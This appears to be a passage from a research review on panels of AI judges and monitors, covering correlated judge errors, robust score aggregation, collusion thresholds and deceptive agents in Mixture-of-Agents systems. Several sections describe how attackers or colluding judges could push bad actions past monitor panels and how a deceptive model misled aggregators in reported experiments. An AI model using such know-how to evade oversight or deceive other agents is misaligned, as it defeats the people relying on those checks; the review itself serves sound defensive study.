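The effective number of votes measures how much the judges' errors overlap, not how accurate the panel is. To estimate how much this overlap reduces accuracy, Kohli simulated nine judges with the same individual error patterns as the real ones, but voting independently. Because some items are harder than others, each simulated judge had separate error rates for items on which people mostly agreed, disagreed somewhat or disagreed a lot. Kohli also ran the panel on RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two answers and the right choice is fixed in advance.

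| Task | Effective votes | Panel | Best single judge | Independent voters (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge matched the panel on MNLI, where the difference is within the noise, and beat it on the other three. (The simulated 94% is higher than the 87% for nine voters in Condorcet's setting mainly because MNLI has three labels. Wrong votes can split between two of them, so the right label can win with only four votes.)

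All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items. Independent judges would have produced less than one such item. The judges all gave the same answer on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, or 90.9%, while independent judges would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than divided ones, on which the panel was right only 63.1% of the time. But a scheme that sends only divided votes to a person would miss all 29 unanimous mistakes.

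Difficulty explained only 6.8% of the MNLI gap, or 13.5% when Kohli sorted the items into ten levels instead of three. The levels reflect what people find difficult, so items that are easy for people but hard for language models count as shared error. That seems right for oversight, because a panel of models can't catch those mistakes.

### Why weighting the votes barely helped

Kohli tried giving the judges unequal votes, since some may be better than others or largely duplicate one another. One method weighted judges by their accuracy. Another, Dawid–Skene, estimates each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. The best result from either was on AlphaNLI, where Dawid–Skene raised accuracy from 88.7% to 89.5%, closing 10.5% of the gap to independent voting. On MNLI, Dawid–Skene did worse than a plain majority vote. A third method, which gives less weight to judges with correlated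 errors, closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but cut accuracy on AlphaNLI to 86.2%.

Kohli's explanation is that no weighting can extract a third independent vote from a panel that has only about two. As a limit on accuracy, this is a little too strong, because at least one judge was right on 949 of the 1,000 MNLI items. The difficulty is knowing which judge is right on a given item. Weights reflect how much to trust each judge in general, but a judge that correctly disagrees with the other eight on one item may be wrong to disagree with them on the next. Telling the two cases apart takes information from outside the votes, such as from a check against the original evidence or from monitors that read different records.

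### The human comparison and its limits

Panels of people did better, with 5.8 effective votes on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. Kohli estimated these figures by drawing ten labels at random from the hundred on each item, so they describe hypothetical panels of interchangeable people. The comparison also favours people because the answer key is the most common label among the same hundred. If most people misread a sentence, their mistake counts as the correct answer, and models that interpret the sentence correctly are marked wrong.

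Many of the items are also ambiguous. Of the 51 items on which every judge failed, 36 came from the third of the dataset with the most human disagreement. On average, 35% of the people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer, so some of these verdicts were probably defensible. But ambiguity can't explain most of the overlap in the judges' errors. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still had only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, which has fixed answers, it had fewer effective votes than on any of the inference datasets.

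Kohli's judges are also older models, several of them well behind the current best. The evidence suggests that newer models make more similar mistakes, which would make the problem worse over time.

### More accurate models share more errors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined more than 350 models, mostly through their recorded answers to multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even after allowing for those similarities.

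Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same pattern in recent judges. On 400 RewardBench items, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91–93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges provided 1.41 effective votes. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using judges from different companies made little difference. Top models from different providers had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for three Gemini models.

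Five much weaker open-weight models, each used with two prompts, gave 3.75 effective votes on the same items. Their majority was right only 60% of the time (counting ties as errors), while the three top models reached 93.3%. Anyone choosing between these two panels by effective votes alone would have picked the less accurate one. Combining six top models with the five weaker ones gave 3.83 effective votes and 91.5% accuracy. On a second dataset, about which of two answers is safer, a mixed panel like this was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

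Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why accuracy can matter more than diversity. Suppose two models check false claims and wrongly accept them at rates p₁ and p₂, with error correlation ρ. The probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is what correlation adds. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and ρ is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering ρ to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%. Keeping ρ at 0.36 but lowering each model's acceptance rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%.

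Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations, which are averages for pairs of models from the same family and from different families. They tested 15 open-weight models and read each one's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations. Pairing across families lowered shared acceptance from 9.8% to 8.9% with one kind of probe and raised it slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%, with another. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so which two models are paired matters far more than whether they come from different companies.

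They also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key, by asking both models about a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models agreed on in their written answers was false. This check could prove that at least 2% to 11% was false. It misses shared errors when the models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, and a well-trained judge is more likely to err in that way.

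### One input against the whole panel

The table of nine monitors in the first section showed how many colluders it takes to push through a bad action when the honest monitors err independently. With correlated errors, an attacker may need no colluders. If two judges have the same error rate p and their errors have correlation φ, then when one is wrong about an item, the other is wrong with probability p + φ(1 − p). For Kohli's panel on MNLI, with an average error rate of 32.5%, this probability is 59%. So when one judge errs, an average of 4.7 of the other eight also err, which puts more than half of the panel in the wrong. With independent errors, only 2.6 of the eight would also err on average, and the panel would usually outvote them.

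The effect is larger for the three top models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Each errs about 8% of the time, but when one errs, each of the others has about a 60% chance of erring too. Someone who finds an input that misleads one of these judges therefore has a good chance of winning the vote. An attacker can also choose what to submit and will look for items like the 51 that every judge got wrong, so the panel's average accuracy overstates how well it protects against attacks.

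Even a judge with a different design may offer little protection against shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares three language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On 84 ratings where Jev was confidently wrong, according to human raters, the language models gave the same wrong rating in 96.0% of their verdicts, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For a second classifier of this kind, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of these cases may reflect rating conventions that the human raters followed but nobody had told the judges about.

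These are all ordinary errors. None of the studies included attempts to mislead the judges. An attack that relies on a quirk of one model may fail against the others.

Measuring the correlation in advance may not reveal judges that fail together. Hossain and colleagues altered an answer key so that judges with a strong bias towards one answer position would be wrong together on 20% of the items. Only 79% of the verdicts supported by at least three quarters of the panel were then right. Yet the judges' votes were less correlated on the altered items, and the effective number of votes calculated from that correlation rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so the panel appeared more independent even though its decisions had got worse.

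### When a panel is still worth having

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) made the original case for panels of AI judges. Its Panel of LLM Evaluators combined three small models from different companies (Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5). The paper compared the panel with GPT-4, then the usual judge, at deciding whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. It measured agreement with human judges using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. On three sets of questions, the panel scored 0.763, 0.906 and 0.867, and GPT-4 scored 0.627, 0.841 and 0.830. The panel also cost seven to eight times less, and its scores were less distorted by judges favouring their own model's answers.

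GPT-4 scored lower partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its score on the first set from 0.627 to 0.725, still below the panel. Kohli describes the study as a comparison with the average judge, but Verga and colleagues also report each member's score. The panel beat all three members on two of the three sets, by 0.014 and 0.004, and scored 0.006 below Haiku on the third. *SynthAVE* (2026), a product-labelling study, is a clearer exception to Kohli's pattern. Its 21 judge configurations provided only about 2.6 effective votes, but the panel outperformed each of them.

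A benchmark of Colombian law gave the opposite result. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote scored 0.843, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone scored 0.905, and three other models also beat the vote. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but those that failed chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Manrique and colleagues attribute the poor result to correlated errors. The weaker models must have contributed too, since the lowest scored 0.577 and its vote counted as much as Gemini's.

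The results are easier to reconcile if comparisons with the panel's average member are kept separate from comparisons with its best member. The 15 models averaged 0.746 on Colombian law, and their vote scored almost ten points higher. Kohli's panel also beat its average member on MNLI, by more than four points. Whether a panel beats its best member depends on how unequal the members are as well as on how much their errors overlap. The three small models in the 2024 panel were close in quality, so even a modest amount of independent information could put the panel slightly ahead of the best one. On Colombian law, the panel combined the best model's vote with those of much worse models.

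However, finding the best judge requires an answer key, and the best judge varies by task. In Kohli's tests it was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI. A developer who can't tell in advance which judge to trust can use a panel to avoid choosing a bad one. This benefit is real but much smaller than Condorcet's theorem would suggest.

A developer with some labelled examples can build a better panel than one made up of the most accurate models. Li and colleagues started with the top five or seven judges and replaced at most two of them with models that made different mistakes. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and one of their diversity measures rose by 25% to 56%. The added models ranked between 15th and 32nd individually, and the models they replaced were among the top six. They chose and scored these panels on the same items, so the gains would probably be smaller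 on new ones.

All of this concerns judges that make mistakes but are not corrupted, and that have one vote each. *RoPoLL* shows that when a panel averages numerical scores instead, as Verga and colleagues' panel did in one test, a single corrupted judge can move the result arbitrarily far unless a more robust rule replaces the average.

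## Averaging judges' scores when some judges fail

Averaging scores keeps information that a vote discards, such as whether a judge found an answer slightly poor or terrible. But a failing judge shifts the average more the further its score is from the others. *RoPoLL*, a study by three researchers at Amazon Web Services, measured how much harm this does and how much other ways of combining scores reduce it.

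The team ran 13 open-weight judges, ranging from 4 billion to 675 billion parameters, on three benchmarks that have reference scores. HelpSteer 2 has human ratings of five attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness, on a scale from 0 to 4. UltraFeedback has GPT-4's ratings of four attributes from 1 to 5. HelpSteer 3 has human preferences between two answers, which the team turned into a single number from −4 to 4. The team formed panels of three judges and replaced up to 50% of the scores with bad ones.

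### The contamination model

The study uses a model that the statistician Peter Huber proposed in 1964. Most of the time, judge i works normally and its scores scatter around the true score. With probability αᵢ it fails, and its score can then be anything. The distribution of its scores is

(1 − αᵢ)Pᵢ + αᵢQᵢ,

where Pᵢ is centred on the true score and Qᵢ is arbitrary. Nobody can see which scores came from Qᵢ. Since Qᵢ can be anything, the model covers a judge that gives everyone top marks, a program that records 0 when it can't read an answer, and a coalition that picks its scores to do harm.

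The assumption that working judges' scores centre on the truth is optimistic. On UltraFeedback, the Claude models rated truthfulness 0.5 to 0.8 points lower than the GPT-4 reference, and several smaller models rated answers too high by similar amounts. A good aggregation rule can limit the effect of a few outliers but can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares.

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of scores that someone must corrupt to move the result arbitrarily far. For an average of N scores, it is 1/N. Among rules whose result rises by one point when every score does, the highest possible breakdown point is about one half. A rule that reaches this limit fails when two of three judges are corrupt, or three of five. Four judges are no safer than three, because two corrupt judges are still enough to make the rule fail.

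### Means and medians

Suppose four judges score an answer 3 and a fifth scores it 0. The mean is 2.4, a score that no judge gave. A trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, which gives 3. But the developer has to guess how many scores to drop, and a wrong guess either keeps bad scores or discards good ones. The median, the middle score, is also 3 and doesn't require that guess.

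When each judge rates several attributes, the coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately. The geometric median instead treats each judge's list of scores as a point in space and finds the point z with the smallest total distance to all of them:

minimise ‖z − y₁‖ + ‖z − y₂‖ + … + ‖z − y_N‖.

The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, and the squaring gives distant scores a lot of influence. In the geometric median, every judge pulls on z equally hard, however far away its scores are, so a tight majority keeps z near its own scores. With only one attribute, the geometric median is the ordinary median. Groups of agents without a leader can also use the geometric median to agree on a value.

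With more than one attribute, no general formula gives the geometric median directly. *RoPoLL* uses a method that Endre Weiszfeld published in 1937:

1. Start at the mean.
2. Measure the distance dᵢ from the current point to each judge's scores.
3. Move to the weighted average in which each judge has weight 1/dᵢ.
4. Repeat until the point barely moves.

Each new point is therefore

z = (y₁/d₁ + … + y_N/d_N) / (1/d₁ + … + 1/d_N).

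In the example, the method starts at 2.4. The four judges who gave 3 are 0.6 away and get a weight of 1.67 each, while the judge who gave 0 is 2.4 away and gets 0.42. The weighted average is 2.82. The next steps give 2.95 and 2.99, and the result approaches 3. A minimum value for dᵢ prevents division by zero if the point lands exactly on a judge's scores. The calculation takes microseconds, far less time than running a single judge.

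The geometric median also comes with a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the bad judges do. If a share α of the panel is bad and the rest lie within distance r of the truth, the result lies within

r(1 − α) / √(1 − 2α)

of the truth. The factor multiplying r is 1.03 when 20% of the panel is bad, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%.

*RoPoLL* prefers the geometric median to the coordinate-wise one because a bad list of scores can look plausible on each attribute but strange as a whole. Its example has a true score of (2.5, 2.5) and a bad judge who gives (0, 5). The example doesn't really separate the two rules, since three honest judges near the truth would keep both medians close to it. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (2021) points to a clearer difference. The geometric median is always a weighted average of the judges' scores, but the coordinate-wise median may not be. If three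 judges each give 1 to a different attribute and 0 to the other two, the coordinate-wise median is 0 on all three attributes, while the geometric median is 1/3 on each.

However, the coordinate-wise median is harder to manipulate by exaggeration. On a single attribute, a judge whose honest score is below the median can't lower it by reporting 0 instead, whereas any exaggeration moves an average.

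### How far one judge can move the average

A conference abstract for *RoPoLL* states that averaging "admits unbounded bias from even a single corrupted judge". The proof places the bad score so far from the truth that the error remains large even after it is divided by the number of judges. For example, one judge has to be 50 points off to move an average of five scores by 10 points, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 4. Scores outside the scale do occur, but the lowest in the HelpSteer 2 data was −1.

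If the program that reads the scores clips them to a range from 0 to K, one judge out of N can move the average by at most K/N. On a scale from 0 to 4, that is 1.33 points with three judges, 0.8 with five and 0.44 with nine. A larger panel therefore limits the effect of a single bad judge, but it doesn't help in the same way if every judge fails at the same rate α, because the average bias can then reach αK in a panel of any size.

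Even a limited shift in the average can change the panel's decision. Suppose the panel in the example releases any answer that averages at least 2.5. If all five judges give an answer 3, the panel releases it. If one gives 0 instead, the average falls to 2.4 and the panel blocks the answer, although four of the five judges would have released it. A bad judge can change the decision with a smaller distortion of its own score when the honest average is closer to the threshold.

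Taking the median turns the decision into a majority vote. With an odd number of judges, the median reaches 2.5 exactly when more than half of them give at least 2.5, so one judge can decide the case only when the others split evenly.

Even so, bad judges can affect a median without being in the majority. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which rates the harm in medical AI answers by the median of five judges' scores, says the result equals the median of the three reliable judges' scores when the other two judges are bad. This isn't quite right, because if the reliable judges give 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and the bad ones both give 1, the median is 0.3, not 0.2. Two bad judges can't push the result outside the range of the reliable scores, but they can push it to either end of that range. With a threshold of 0.25, the change from 0.2 to 0.3 would change the decision.

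### Results by type of failure

*RoPoLL* measures error as root mean square error, which counts large mistakes more heavily than small ones.

| Replacement scores | Average compared with geometric median |
|---|---|
| Far outside the scale | Error 10 to 1,000 times as large, roughly |
| Each attribute randomly at the bottom or top of the scale | Larger error whenever 10% or more of the scores were bad |
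| All zeros, or the true scores reversed | Within 0.3 points |
| Reference score plus random noise | Slightly smaller error |
| None | Smaller error, by up to about 6% |

The largest gap between the average and the geometric median came on HelpSteer 2, with 40% of the scores replaced by values far outside the scale. The average had an error of about 4,951 and the geometric median had an error of 9.2, both useless on a scale from 0 to 4. The geometric median failed because, at that rate, two or more of the three judges are bad in 35% of cases. Clipping the scores to that range would have kept every error below about 4 under either rule, so the gap mostly reflects the lack of a range check.

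The results for random extremes are better evidence, because those scores stay on the scale. With 30% of scores replaced, a panel of three small judges had an error of 1.18 with the geometric median, 19% less than the roughly 1.45 with the average, at no extra cost. Mistral-Large-3, a single judge with 18 times as many parameters as the whole panel, had an error of 1.55. That comparison is less fair, since a single judge has no other scores to offset its bad ones.

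For zeros and reversed scores, *RoPoLL* attributes the small difference to bad scores cancelling out around the middle of the scale, but zero is the bottom of the HelpSteer 2 scale. Part of the reason may be that panels of three often lose their majority of working judges. Suppose three judges give exactly the true score when they work and 0 when they fail, and each fails independently with probability r. Each failed judge lowers the average by a third of the true score, while the median stays correct after one failure and drops to 0 after two or more. As a share of the squared true score, the mean squared error is (r + 2r²)/3 for the average and 3r² − 2r³ for the median. The median does better only if r is below 1/6, so at a 30% failure rate the average has the smaller error.

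However, squared error is a poor guide when the panel has to approve or reject an answer. If the true score is 3 and the threshold is 2.5, a single zero lowers the average of three judges to 2. At a failure rate of 30%, using the average blocks a good answer 66% of the time, compared with 22% for the median.

To check whether the geometric median's advantage came from ordinary imprecision, the team replaced scores with the reference score plus random noise. All the rules became more accurate as more scores were replaced, which means the noisy reference was closer to the truth than the judges' own scores. The average did slightly better than the other rules, as theory predicts for errors centred on the truth. This shows which rule works best for each kind of failure, but not how often real judges fail in each way.

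The study recommends about three judges for panels like these, because adding a fourth barely reduced the error. But it didn't test panels larger than four, and a panel needs five judges for good scores to remain the majority when two judges fail. If each score has an independent 30% chance of being bad, most of the scores will be bad in 16% of cases with five judges, compared with 22% with three.

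### Failures without an attacker

Many bad scores come from ordinary formatting problems. The program couldn't read 0.6% of the 13 judges' answers on HelpSteer 2 and 3.4% on HelpSteer 3. *RoPoLL* reports a maximum of 33% on HelpSteer 3 and attributes it to the smallest judge, Gemma-4B. However, none of the 13 exceeds 16% in the chart of individual judges in the paper's shorter workshop version. The 33% appears to belong to one of three Claude models that the team also ran on that benchmark.

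Even the lower rates matter near a threshold. If each of three judges independently returns an unreadable answer 3.4% of the time and the program records it as 0, averaging the scores in the earlier example wrongly blocks 9.9% of good answers, while taking the median blocks 0.3%.

The replacement value also determines which way the panel errs. When the score measures quality, recording a failed verdict as 0 makes the panel more likely to wrongly block an answer. *No-Harm-Jury* scores harm, so a 0 would count an unreadable verdict as a finding that the answer is harmless. This never happened in its reported runs, and its software has an option to exclude such verdicts.

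Leaving judges out also has a drawback, because it shrinks the panel. *DLawBench* (2026), a test of AI legal consultation, normally takes the median of three judges' scores but excludes any judge made by the same company as the model under test. When only two judges remain, it averages their scores, so either judge can move the result by up to half the scale. The choice between median and mean matters even without any cheating. *DLawBench* compared the two on 168,383 sets of three scores. On the two parts of its rubric that call for the most professional judgement, switching from median to mean would change more than half of the scores by over 0.05.

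In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check whether feedback on students' faulty Python programs was valid. Of the verdicts, 9.7% were missing or malformed, even though no attacker was involved. The team used majority votes to estimate how much of each feedback-writing model's output was valid, and the worst estimate was off by 14.8 percentage points. Repairing most of the missing verdicts reduced the largest error to 4.8 points.

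### When judges fail together

*RoPoLL* corrupts each score independently, so its experiments don't show what happens when several judges fail on the same item, but its data suggest that this is common. For each item, the study recorded whether each judge's scores fell within a set distance of the reference. The average correlation between judges on this measure was 0.45 to 0.53, depending on the benchmark and the distance. At that level of correlation, a panel of three is equivalent to only about 1.5 independent judges.

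A median becomes unreliable when most of the judges fail. Suppose each judge fails 10% of the time. If failures are independent, most of the panel fails in 2.8% of cases with three judges and 0.09% with nine. Now suppose each judge still fails 10% of the time, but in half of cases the judges either all fail or all work, and in the other half they fail independently. The correlation between failures is then 0.5, and most of the panel fails in 6.4% of cases with three judges and 5.0% with nine, so tripling the panel helps little. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) likewise found that the size of a jury mattered less than the dependence between its members' errors.

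*RoPoLL* extends its guarantee to correlated judges, but the extended guarantee is uninformative for panels like these. It holds with probability at least 1 − 1/(β²n), where n is the effective number of votes and β is a margin that must be below one half. This bound is above zero only if n exceeds 4. With a correlation of 0.45 between judges, n can't exceed about 2.2, however many judges a developer adds. The paper acknowledges that the bound gives no useful probability for its panels of three.

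If most of the judges are corrupt, no rule can recover the truth from the scores alone. Suppose three judges give 0 and two give 3. The truth may be 3, with three corrupt judges, or 0, with two corrupt judges. The scores are the same either way, so any rule must give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in at least one.

### Blocking when any monitor objects

When a false approval would be much worse than a false block, a developer may choose a one-sided rule, such as blocking an action if any monitor objects or, with scores, using the lowest one. The table shows how many of nine judges must collude to change a decision under different rules. Scores run from 0 to 4, and the approval threshold is 2.5. Honest judges give a good action 3 and a bad one 2, while colluders give 0 or 4, whichever favors the decision they want.

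| Rule | Colluders needed to block a good action | Colluders needed to approve a bad action |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 3 |
| Trimmed mean (drops two scores at each end) | 3 | 4 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Lowest score | 1 | 9 |

Using the lowest score protects best against false approvals and worst against false blocks. More generally, if m objections out of N block an action, m colluding judges can block a good action and N − m + 1 can approve a bad one. The two numbers add to N + 1, so making one kind of attack harder makes the other easier. The average protects less well than the median against both.

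Honest mistakes also add up when a single objection is enough to block an action. If each of nine monitors wrongly objects to 5% of good actions, independently of the others, the panel blocks 37% of those actions. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, Ullah and Serwadda (2026) tested juries of one to six models that accepted a database query only if every member approved. Larger juries accepted fewer wrong queries but also fewer correct ones.

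In the study of programming feedback, the 14 judges unanimously accepted only about 58% of the valid items, so a rule that rejected an item whenever any judge objected could have lost up to 42% of them. It would still have let through the 26% of invalid items that every judge missed. Jain and colleagues got better results by rejecting an item when at least four judges objected. This caught 30.9% of invalid items, compared with 19.2% for a majority vote, and still accepted 95.5% of valid ones. However, they needed human-labelled examples to choose that threshold. The rule would also have let any four colluding judges block any item, though none of the judges in the study was trying to block good ones.

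Ullah and Serwadda defend unanimity partly because a rejected query goes to a person, who can still accept it. False blocks therefore do little harm as long as they are rare. But a single monitor that rejects everything would send every action to the reviewers. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, people caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, so too many false blocks could lead reviewers to approve dangerous actions.

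## One model writing the answer from other models' drafts

A developer can give all the drafts to one more model and have it write the answer, instead of counting votes or averaging scores. This model can produce the right answer even when only a minority of the drafts are correct, but a single wrong draft can also lead it to a wrong answer.

### The Mixture-of-Agents design

*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known version, which arranges the models in layers. The models in the first layer, called proposers, each draft an answer to the user's question. Each model in the next layer reads the question and all of those drafts, then writes a new draft. A single model in the last layer writes the answer the user sees. The models need no extra training because they exchange only text.

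The standard version used six open-weight models in three layers, with Qwen1.5-110B writing the final answer. The team tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4-based judge compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model. After a correction for answer length, the six-model system won 65.1% of its comparisons. GPT-4o, previously the top model, won 57.5%.

In a two-layer version, the win rate rose from 47.8% with one draft to 61.3% with six drafts from different models. Six drafts from the same model reached only 56.7%, so variety helped as well as number. The choice of final model mattered even more. With the same six models writing drafts, the win rate ranged from 41.5% to 61.3% depending on which model wrote the final answer. WizardLM was the best of the six at drafting but only third best at writing the final answer.

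The final model did more than select the best draft, since the same model did clearly worse when it had to choose one draft unchanged. Maryanskyy (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, found the opposite in an experiment on 42 tasks. Choosing one draft worked better than merging them, and merged answers lost to a single model's answers more than 80% of the time. Maryanskyy's explanation is that a mixed team helps only if the aggregation step is good enough, and otherwise does harm.

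### Reading drafts instead of counting votes

If nine monitors decide by majority vote and the honest ones never err, it takes five colluders to get a bad action approved. There is no such threshold for a model that writes the answer from drafts, because its answer depends on the drafts' content. One persuasive draft may outweigh several others, whether it is right or wrong. The standard instructions warn the final model that some drafts may be biased or incorrect, but nothing guarantees that it will recognise which, and no later step can correct its answer.

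The final model can also lose a correct minority view when nobody is trying to deceive it. In an example from *AgentCollabBench* (2026), GPT-4.1 mini merged three models' outputs into a plan for a data system. The plan left out one model's requirements for how long to keep raw data and for disguising personal details. Readers of a fluent merged text get no sign that anything is missing, whereas a two-to-one vote would show them that one model disagreed.

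### One deceiver among seven models

Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested what happens when one of the models deceives the others. They put three models in the first layer, three in the second and one at the end. Most were versions of Llama 3.1, Mixtral and WizardLM, which newer models have since outperformed.

On AlpacaEval, Llama-3.1-70B won 38.1% of comparisons alone and 49.2% as the final model of the group. When one model in the second layer, the larger Llama-3.1-405B, argued for false conclusions, the win rate fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the gain. Making the model in that position deceptive instead of honest lowered the win rate by 7.0 points when it was Llama-3.1-8B and by 4.5 points when it was Mixtral-8x22B.

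The second test used 500 hard reading-comprehension questions, each with four possible answers. The final model had no access to the text and relied on the other models' explanations. The honest models had the right answer and could argue for it but not name it. With the text split between these models and Mixtral as the final model, accuracy was 92.8%. One deceiver in the second layer, which argued for a wrong answer and against the right one, cut this to 44.3%. Mixtral alone, without the text or any help, scored 37.9%.

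The final model read only the three drafts from the second layer, so the one deceiver among the seven models wrote a third of what the final model read. A majority vote of those three would have produced the right answer if the two honest models had voted for it.

### Position, size and divided information

A single deceiver did much less damage when every model except the final one had the whole text. The table shows accuracy when the deceivers argued against the right answer and could see the honest models' drafts.

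| Final model | No deceiver | One deceiver | Four deceivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.2% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.4% | 87.8% | 29.4% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 99.0% | 91.8% | 34.3% |

A larger final model resisted deception better, though most of the improvement came between the two smaller sizes. But on AlpacaEval, one deceptive model did about the same damage regardless of the final model's size.

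Splitting the text made deception more effective, probably because an honest model can't contradict a claim about a part it hasn't read. But splitting explains only part of the difference between the 44.3% in the main test and the figures in the table. In the main test, the deceiver also ignored the honest drafts, and Mixtral was easier to mislead than Llama. The false argument did more harm than missing text did. With the text still split, removing the deceiver's draft raised accuracy by 45 points with Mixtral as the final model and by 26 with Llama-3.1-70B, even though this also removed the deceiver's part of the text.

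Surprisingly, deceivers did more harm in the first layer than in the second. With three deceivers in the first layer and Llama-3.1-70B as the final model, accuracy was 23.2%, slightly worse than guessing. Yet every draft the final model read came from an honest model that had the text and knew the right answer. With the three deceivers in the second layer instead, every draft came from a deceiver, but accuracy was 64.2%. Wolf and colleagues' explanation is that deceivers in the first layer contaminate the honest drafts that follow, whereas deceivers in the second layer read honest drafts first, which weakens their deception. When the team made the deceivers ignore those drafts, deceivers closer to the final model did more harm.

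### Defences that assume an honest majority

The team proposed four defences, partly inspired by the election of the Doge of Venice. In two of them, Dropout & Vote and Dropout & Cluster, the final model answers once for every non-empty subset of the three drafts, producing seven answers. Dropout & Vote takes the most common answer. Dropout & Cluster sorts the seven into two groups by similarity of meaning, discards the smaller group and has the final model write a new answer from the larger one. Cluster & Filter takes less compute because it sorts the three drafts and discards the smaller group before the final model reads anything. Cluster & Prompt gives the final model all the drafts, each labelled with its group.

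| Defence against one deceiver | Reading accuracy | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 37.9% |
| Cluster & Prompt | 55% | not tested |
| Dropout & Vote | 61% | not applicable |
| Dropout & Cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster & Filter | 82% | 50.2% |
| No deceiver present | 92% | 49.2% |

Dropout & Vote may have done poorly because each draft appears in four of the seven selections, which gave the deceiver a chance to influence a majority of the votes. Cluster & Prompt left the decision to the model that was already being misled.

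The two best defences assume that honest drafts resemble one another and outnumber the deceptive ones. With three drafts, that means at most one deceiver. If two deceivers wrote similar drafts, those drafts would form the larger group, and Cluster & Filter would discard the only honest one. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences only against a single deceiver.

Wang, Chen and Gong (2026), in *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design*, tested a related rule in which a manager model summarises the responses of ten agents, two of them malicious. The agents ran on a mix of recent models, including three versions of GPT-5.6. Attackers could often change the result even without knowing the honest responses, the aggregation rule or the manager's model. On news tasks, they made the final answer wrong 61% of the time and got the specific wrong answer they wanted 49% of the time. Two malicious agents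 out of ten would be far too few to win a vote against honest agents who agreed.

Their defence returns one response unchanged. It scores each response by adding up its similarities to its closest neighbours, then picks the response with the highest total. If there are m responses and at most f are malicious, it counts m − f − 2 neighbours, which is six in this case. This kept the attack success rate close to 0%, even when the attackers knew the rule.

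The rule has only a loose guarantee. If every honest response has a similarity of at least 0.98 to the correct answer, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the chosen response has a similarity of at least about 0.80. That may not be enough when a single wrong figure matters. The developer also has to know the largest possible number of malicious agents, and these agents must be a minority. Because the rule favours the most typical response, it loses the main advantage of having a model read the drafts, which is that the model can side with a correct minority.

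### When most of the models are corrupted

Voting, like scoring, fails when most of the models are corrupted. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that an aggregation rule cannot withstand both a corrupted minority and a slight corrupted majority if it uses only the final answers and treats all models and all answers alike.

The proposed alternative lets the models influence one another while they write the answers they will vote on. Five models take turns extending a shared answer, adding at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words) per turn. An honest model can therefore insert a correction in the middle of an argument, and later models read it before they continue. The group writes five answers this way and then votes.

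The experiments covered five open-weight models and six sets of problems in mathematics and logic. The corrupted models received a private hint favouring a wrong answer. When they were the majority, shared writing raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 percentage points over a plain vote. When they were a minority, the average difference was only 0.1 points, but shared writing was much less accurate than the vote in some cases. The table shows results on AQuA, a set of algebra problems.

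| Model | Corrupted | Majority vote | Shared writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 2 of 5 | 77.8% | 79.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3 of 5 | 11.1% | 68.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 4 of 5 | 3.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 2 of 5 | 81.2% | 64.1% |
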